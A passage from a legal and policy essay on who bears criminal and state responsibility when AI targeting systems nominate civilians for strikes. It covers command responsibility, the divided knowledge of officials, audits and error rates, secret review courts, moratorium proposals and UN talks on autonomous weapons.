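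The general never saw Daran's file, but he may be liable under the doctrine of *command responsibility*. A superior is guilty if subordinates under his effective control committed crimes, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to do what he reasonably could to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute applies the "should have known" standard, which is one of negligence, to military commanders. It holds civilian superiors liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that a commander at least had "reason to know", meaning he already had information that should have alerted him.

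The doctrine of command responsibility looks well suited to automated nomination because the ICC standard for commanders covers negligence. Scharf and Bazzy propose that judges treat software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to test, monitor and correct it, and could not accept its recommendations blindly. They would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders of a kind.

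But under this doctrine, a superior is responsible for someone else's crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and if the analyst and the approving commander honestly thought Daran was a fighter, they probably didn't commit one either. The general may have been grossly careless in adopting the system, but there is no crime he failed to prevent. The engineer has no power to discipline soldiers. Scharf and Bazzy present their proposal as something judges could adopt, but it would require a considerable change in the law.

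Prosecutors could instead accuse the general of ordering unlawful attacks. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held in 2004 that someone who gives an order is liable if he is aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying it out will involve a crime. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the Minab strike are more exposed than those who carried it out. He suggests that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's praise for "maximum lethality" could count against him, but only if prosecutors connected his words to a change in the rules that led to the attack.

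### When nobody knows enough

Governments divide secrets so that each person sees only what the job requires. In Daran's case, the knowledge might be divided like this:

| Person | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Which kinds of people the criteria cover | That Daran exists |
| Engineer | That about half of the people flagged are civilians | That the air force kills people because of their scores |
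| Analyst | Daran's phone records and score | How often such scores are wrong |
| Commander | A summary calling Daran a courier | That the description came from a score |

Someone who knew everything in the middle column could hardly approve the strike without being reckless. But each of the four can truthfully deny having known of a substantial risk to a civilian, and criminal courts do not normally add one person's knowledge to another's. Each restriction may have a good security reason, such as keeping the list of targets from a spy who recruited the engineer. Anyone who divided up the knowledge to keep commanders innocent would have a guilty mind himself, but a prosecutor would have to find evidence of that motive in the same classified files.

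Something like this may have happened at Minab. An analyst knew that the building had changed, DIA staff knew that the records were old, and the officers who chose the targets had a label. Woodcock and Dorsey think AI makes such cases harder to investigate because it obscures how information reaches the person deciding, making it difficult to establish what information was available and who ignored it.

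An opposing view is that the commander in the table broke the law by approving a target on grounds she could not examine. Those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to verify the target, and Woodcock and Dorsey argue that this duty depends on being able to meaningfully assess and challenge the information beforehand. Bo says that targeting platforms can flag how old their data are, so a force that fails to use that function, or feeds the system outdated data, has already failed to take a feasible precaution.

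Commanders have always relied on informants whose names they were not allowed to know, as armed forces can point out in reply, but the officer who handles an informant can usually say how often the informant has been right. For software, the equivalent is a measured error rate for scores like Daran's. A commander who has that figure may reasonably approve some targets without understanding the model, much as a doctor relies on a blood test. If she has neither the figure nor the reasons for the nomination, she has no basis for judging whether the target is lawful, and the opposing view then seems right.

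This view could support a charge of neglecting her duty, but it would not make her a war criminal, since a failure of precaution is not in itself a war crime. If she realised that she could not examine the grounds but approved the strike anyway, recklessness would be easier to prove, because she was aware of a risk.

### The state

A state is legally responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and agencies. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which Hathaway and Khan summarise, it is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, including contractors. A state that helps another to break the law can be responsible too, so an ally that supplied Daran's phone records might be.

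A state can be responsible for a wrongly nominated target even if nobody is guilty of a crime, because the duty to take feasible precautions does not depend on what anyone knew or intended. A court would ask whether the state did what was practicable to verify the target. Divided knowledge between offices is therefore a much weaker excuse for the state than for its officials. The analyst who noticed the change at Minab and the officers who attacked the school all worked for the United States, which could have passed the analyst's information to the officers.

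However, the state does not have to pay for every mistake. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues that an honest mistake violates the laws of war only if it is unreasonable. He thought NATO's bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade was probably unreasonable, because NATO could have taken many precautions to avoid it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) took a similar view of Minab, arguing that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If the air force had checked Daran's file thoroughly and still got it wrong, his family might have no claim.

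After a violation, the Geneva Conventions also oblige states to search for and prosecute people accused of grave breaches, and to suppress other violations. The American inquiry into Minab is an administrative investigation, which can recommend further action but can't convict anyone. An unnamed official told NPR that it would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". The official seemed to assume that the strike was a mistake and not a crime. Kumar argues that an administrative investigation cannot by itself satisfy the duty to prosecute. She objects that earlier American inquiries concentrated on the rules of engagement and didn't investigate possible war crimes.

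A secret inquiry does little for the families. In their letter about Minab (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the Democratic senators gave the Pentagon until 20 July to finish its investigation. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no publication before the 3 November elections. The Associated Press (2026) found that the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the deaths had made independent reporting harder.

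A state that has broken the law owes full reparation, which includes compensation and rehabilitation. The United States has usually made *ex gratia* payments instead, which are gifts made without admitting wrongdoing. Kumar notes that they aren't intended to meet the legal standard. Forcing a state to pay more is difficult. International courts generally need its consent to hear a case, and relatives who sue in American courts face the barriers that defeated the bin Ali Jaber family. Daran's government may have supported the air campaign and may not want to bring a claim. Rona considers both criminal and state accountability for Minab unlikely.

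Hathaway, who wrote the article's proposals for reform without Khan, would still focus more on state responsibility than on prosecutions. She argues that convicting more individuals would not reduce errors caused by faulty systems, and that stressing states' legal duty to correct those systems would be more effective. In Daran's case, convicting the engineer would leave the other repairers in the province on the list.

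### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some lawyers and philosophers argue that AI creates a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine contributes to a wrongful death and no person meets the conditions for blame. They reason that the software learned a rule nobody wrote, its developers could not foresee whom it would wrongly flag, and the officers had reasonable grounds to trust it. Guido Acquaviva, whom Scharf and Bazzy cite, notes that command responsibility was designed for human subordinates and may leave such a gap when machines take over the subordinates' work.

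The law judges many targeting decisions by what a reasonable commander would do. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that this standard could shift as fast approval becomes normal, which may be a more serious problem. They cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's model Grok, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 an hour. A single reviewer would then have 3.6 seconds for each target. If courts came to accept that pace as reasonable, they might excuse errors that are unlawful today, and the state would escape responsibility along with its officers. Woodcock and Dorsey expect legal responsibility to become harder to assign, though they do not think AI removes it.

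By contrast, Scharf and Bazzy maintain that courts can adapt existing doctrines without new rules. Their best argument is that people are involved throughout. Somebody chose the training data, set the threshold and decided to use the system, and a person approved each strike. A force that has measured its error rate can also foresee roughly how many people like Daran it will kill, so it doesn't matter much that nobody could foresee his name.

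The gap also existed before the software. People chose the targets in the Kabul strike of 2021 and at the hospital in Kunduz, and nobody faced criminal charges for either. A Dutch court, by contrast, convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, although the crew that fired the missile probably thought it was a military aircraft. The court could apply ordinary murder law because it did not accept that the men had soldiers' legal immunity for lawful acts of war. States created this gap by giving their soldiers that immunity and by leaving recklessness and failures of precaution out of the Rome Statute. AI widens it by causing more honest mistakes and leaving each person involved knowing less.

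States could narrow the gap in criminal responsibility by adopting Ohlin's proposed crime of recklessly attacking civilians. That would cover a commander who ignored a warning about old data, but not one who approved a thousand targets without being told how often the system was wrong.

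## Proposals for review when the criteria stay secret

A commander can learn how often a targeting system is wrong only if someone measures it, and that person has to see part of what the government keeps secret. Proposals for such checks differ mainly in who would do them and at what stage. Hardly any would require a government to publish its target list.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to decide, before they adopt a new weapon or "means or method of warfare", whether international law would forbid its use. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Government lawyers conduct these reviews with access to the design, test results and intended use, none of which outsiders normally see.

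Such a review can catch a system that nobody could use lawfully, for example one that can't tell fighters from civilians at all. It is much less useful for a program that makes suggestions. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, accept that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed. An army could lawfully use a program that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group if analysts checked each name properly, and a lawyer reading the design would not have found the 20-second checks that officers later reported. Assaad and Dorsey add that models and their uses change after the review. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators turned it into a targeting tool by experimenting with it.

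Lawyers could keep up with changes to a targeting system if every important change triggered a new review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, has a clause like this for any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and selects targets. A similar rule for decision-support systems would have required a lawyer to review each lower Lavender threshold and each wider definition of an operative. Each review might have caused a day's delay, at a time when superiors were shouting for more targets.

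### Testing the software and its reviewers

Testers could measure the error rates that legal reviewers accept without checking. They would need cases with known answers, and SKYNET's engineers had very few. Human Rights Watch points out that formal methods of proving software reliable are hard to apply to AI, so developers depend on simulations and trials, which provide only partial evidence of reliability. Data from one war may also be unsuitable for testing a system used in another.

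Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that AI companies set most of their own safety standards and leave the law of war and military decision-making out of their tests. They want states to test the whole system, including the staff, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when people have only seconds to judge its answers.

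A targeting staff could test its reviewers by inserting files on invented civilians among the real nominations and counting how many the reviewers approved. Airports do something similar when their scanners add an image of a fake weapon to the scan of a real suitcase to see whether the screener notices. A technical block would prevent any planted file from reaching a weapon. Testers with clearances would write the files, so the criteria would stay secret, and each file would take a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The test would measure the share of errors that reviewers catch in their actual working conditions, for which the experiment with West Point cadets gave only indirect evidence. It would cover only the kinds of error the testers had thought of, so it would not show whether reviewers catch a wrongly nominated phone repairer if no tester had thought to invent one.

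No armed force appears to have published such a test. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon has published a figure for speed, claiming that the AI assistant AskSage cut the time needed to validate information about a target's civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. They reply that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The saved time could improve accuracy if staff used it for checking, but a force in a hurry will probably use it for more targets.

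### A record of each recommendation

A system could automatically log everything that reviewability requires, including the data, the score, and what each reviewer saw and decided. Investigators with security clearances would read the log after a strike like the one at Minab.

A log can also expose careless review before anyone complains. If an officer has approved 200 files in a row at 20 seconds each, the times are in the log, and an inspector can see the problem without judging any single target. Keeping the log takes almost no time, but it creates a security risk, since a complete record of nominations would be very valuable to a spy. Officers who know that a prosecutor may read their reasons will also write them with the prosecutor in mind.

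Some governments support this idea in principle. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, recommended, among other things, documenting decisions so that accountability for automated weapon systems remains traceable. Of the 80 states represented, only 35 signed.

### Judges and advocates with clearances

After a Senate hearing on drone strikes in 2013, some American politicians and lawyers proposed a special court to approve names for the kill list. Its judges would have seen the evidence and the criteria in secret. In a speech that year, Jeh Johnson, who had just left as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, doubted that judges would want to approve a killing after hearing only the government's side. Congress never created the court.

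A similar court already existed for spying, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests for wiretaps in secret. By the end of 2012 it had rejected 11 of about 34,000 requests. That may mean the requests were good, or that judges who hear only one side find little to object to. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general tried to check 29 of the FBI's applications against their supporting files. Four of the files were missing, and he found apparent errors in all 25 of the other applications. The department later judged nearly all of these errors immaterial, but the judges who approved the applications had no way of finding them.

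An advocate could argue the target's side, which is otherwise missing. Britain uses *special advocates* in some deportation cases. They see the secret evidence and argue against it, but after seeing it they generally may not talk to the person they represent. An advocate for Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, would therefore know about the SIM cards but be unable to ask him about them. She would need her own investigator to find out what Daran does for a living without revealing the reason for asking.

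Volume is the harder problem. Spending an hour on each of the 1,000 targets that Claude reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran war would have taken 125 judges an eight-hour day. For a target that appears suddenly, even an hour is too long. But a court could review the designation criteria and thresholds instead of individual targets. Congress set up a similar arrangement in 2008, when it had the surveillance court annually review the government's secret procedures for choosing foreign targets and left the individual choices to analysts. Such a review would be well placed to catch a criterion as broad as "provides communications support", and it would not delay any strike. Of the proposals that keep the criteria secret, this one deals most directly with criteria that are broader than the law allows.

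### Inquiries and suspensions after a strike

An investigator from outside the chain of command can review an attack afterwards, using facts that nobody had beforehand. Israel's Supreme Court ordered independent inquiries for this reason in 2006. The Netherlands has since held one, after its aircraft hit an ISIS bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015 and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The independent commission reported in January 2025 that the Dutch had depended heavily on American intelligence that they could hardly check themselves. Even an inquiry with full access to its own government's secrets may therefore lack access to an ally's.

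Brian Hudson, whose commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus gave the figure of 13,500 strikes in Iran, wants Congress to add a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the rule would suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The government would also have to explain publicly what part the system had played. He takes the idea from software companies, which stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit.

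This check would disrupt operations more than any of the others. The missiles hit the Minab school on the first day of the war, so the rule might have suspended Maven for nearly the whole campaign. The effect would depend largely on which missions count as comparable. A suspension limited to buildings whose records nobody had reviewed for years would have left most of the campaign unaffected and covered the entries most likely to be wrong. An enemy could also fake evidence of a massacre to get a system switched off, so a third party would have to decide what evidence is credible.

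### An audit of 300 nominations

To find out how often the system is wrong, someone has to re-examine a random sample of nominations, including those that looked sound, because an inquiry into one strike can't establish an error rate.

Suppose a force makes 10,000 nominations in a year, and an inspector with every clearance checks 300 at random and finds nothing wrong. If exactly 1% of all nominations were wrong, the chance that all 300 were right would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean result even less likely. The inspector can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, which still allows for nearly 100 wrong nominations in the 10,000.

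| Nominations re-examined | Found wrong | True error rate probably below | Wrong nominations in 10,000 could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |

If each re-examination took two days, 300 of them would keep three inspectors busy for a year. That is a small workload for a force that makes 10,000 nominations, and no operation has to wait for it.

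The table's figures hold only if the inspector recognises every error, which requires ground truth. An inspector who only rereads the file will usually agree with it, because it still contains whatever misled the analyst. Suppose 10% of nominations are wrong, but only one mistake in 20 is visible in the file. The inspector will then detect an error in one file in 200, and there is a 22% chance that all 300 files will look clean. A clean audit would therefore not be unusual for a force that had wrongly nominated 1,000 people. It would rule out only error rates above about 20%.

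The inspector therefore needs evidence that the nominators did not use. For a building, recent images and a public map may be enough. For people, the evidence would have to come from prisoners, captured membership records, or interviews with neighbours after the strike. Where no such evidence exists, the inspector should record "unknown" and include the share of unknowns in the result. Central Command put 60 of about 80 dead at Baghuz in that category.

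The inspector also has to judge whether the criteria themselves comply with the law. Suppose 60 of the 300 are shopkeepers like Daran, and the secret criteria cover people who provide communications support. An inspector who applies the criteria will report no errors, while one who applies the law will report an error rate of 20%. The inspector general who examined the wiretap applications checked them against their files. That check is useful, but it could miss the error in Daran's case, because every statement in his file might be true.

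The inspector, not the unit, must choose the cases in the sample, which has to include nominations from days when the threshold was low. Separate results for each range of scores would be better than one average, because errors are concentrated near the threshold.

A government could publish the results without revealing its criteria. The enemy would certainly quote the published figure, which is a real drawback, but it already quotes worse figures.

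The United States came closest to trying this in July 2016, when the Director of National Intelligence published totals for 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015. The government reported that the strikes had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants, or roughly 2% to 5% of the dead. Groups that monitored the strikes had counted several times as many civilian deaths. Because the government didn't publish its cases, nobody could work out which deaths it and the groups had classified differently. In 2019 President Trump revoked the requirement to publish annual totals. Such totals can be persuasive only if someone outside the chain of command has seen the cases and vouches for the method.

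### The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan and the bills in Congress

The Pentagon adopted its own programme of checks in August 2022, after the Kabul strike and Khan's reporting on the casualty files. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* created a centre for civilian protection and promised commands specialist staff. It called for measures against misidentification and confirmation bias, including staff assigned to challenge the assumptions behind a target, and for a common system for recording and studying harm. In December 2023 the Pentagon made much of this a standing instruction. The plan addressed the right errors, but only Pentagon staff would see the classified files.

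It also depended on the next secretary. According to the Pentagon, as cited by Shoker and Dorsey, the centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and the department cut or reorganised related jobs elsewhere. Congress had required the centre by law, so the Pentagon could shrink it but could not lawfully abolish it without Congress. If those nine people had reviewed the strikes in Iran, each would have had 1,500 to look at. During the Iran war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military lawyers, who would have to legally review any targeting software. The written rules matter less once the staff have gone, though a later secretary could use them to rebuild the programme.

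The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, revised in January 2023, requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It was written for weapon systems, and a program that only suggests targets to an officer may not count as one. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would close this gap. According to Hudson, it would require the Pentagon to apply its AI policy to software that helps to develop targets or recommend attacks. He notes that it would not suspend a system after a disaster or guarantee the public an explanation. The Pentagon would also still be checking itself.

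### The call for a halt

Some campaigners think these checks come too late for systems already in use. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement of 27 March for the British campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, require states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and let people refuse to have their personal data fed into such systems. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition want a similar moratorium.

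The right to refuse would be hard to exercise. Pakistani phone users did not know that the NSA had their records, and a government at war would treat a request to be left out as suspicious. The "primary basis" limit is also easy to evade, since an army can nearly always cite a second source, even if it is only an analyst who listened for a man's voice.

The first military argument against a halt is that automation protects civilians, because better data and faster analysis make attacks more precise, while tired or vengeful people choose targets badly. The record of human nomination gives this some weight. Khan's survey in northern Iraq found that one strike in five killed a civilian, and a halt would return forces to human nomination. Armed forces also fear losing to an enemy who doesn't stop. In 2025, British troops in Estonia tried out a system called ASGARD, which was meant to cut targeting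 from hours or days to minutes. A force that still needs days may find that its targets have moved or fired first.

Guyot and Moyes answer that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars, where militaries have carried out more attacks with little human evaluation. Shoker and Dorsey likewise describe the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties as poor and contested. They cite Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That count can't show whether AI reduces civilian deaths, because nobody knows how many people the same number of strikes would have killed without it. The armed forces hold data that could show a benefit, but they keep it secret, so nobody else can look for one.

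A narrower halt seems easier to defend than either position. States could stop using software to propose people and places as targets, at least where no one has measured its error rate, but keep using it to remove targets from the list, for example by comparing old entries with current maps. Armed forces would lose most of the gain in speed they are paying for, and outsiders would find compliance very hard to verify.

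### What the UN talks cover

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their expert group two years to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties left open whether the instrument will be binding. The convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms while Russia maintained that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

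The definition in the experts' report of September 2026 covers weapons and technological components operating together that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On its ordinary reading, this excludes systems that only recommend targets. Lavender passed names to officers, and Maven passes suggestions to a staff, so a person intervenes in both cases. The definition sets no minimum for that intervention, so a state could argue that a 20-second check is enough to exclude a system.

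In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari identifies one way targeting software might still fall under the definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The new wording requires only that they operate together and be capable of doing the whole job. Read literally, it could include an analysis program that feeds a network containing an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to conduct a legal review of that program. Sari is unsure whether the drafters intended this. A program that sends its results only to people would remain outside the definition.

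The draft articles would help in some of the cases if states copied them into rules for decision-support systems. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised requirements for realistic testing, traceability and explainability. It also asked the experts to restore a limit they had dropped, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its example of an object the limit would rule out was a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again. The use of the building in Minab had changed in the same way.

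Governments discuss recommendation systems in a separate UN General Assembly process that is at a much earlier stage. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the 2025 resolution that set up a three-day exchange of views. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, and that Russia rejected anything binding. According to Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, the official programme set aside only one hour for proposals for rules, and the participants agreed to meet again but on little else.
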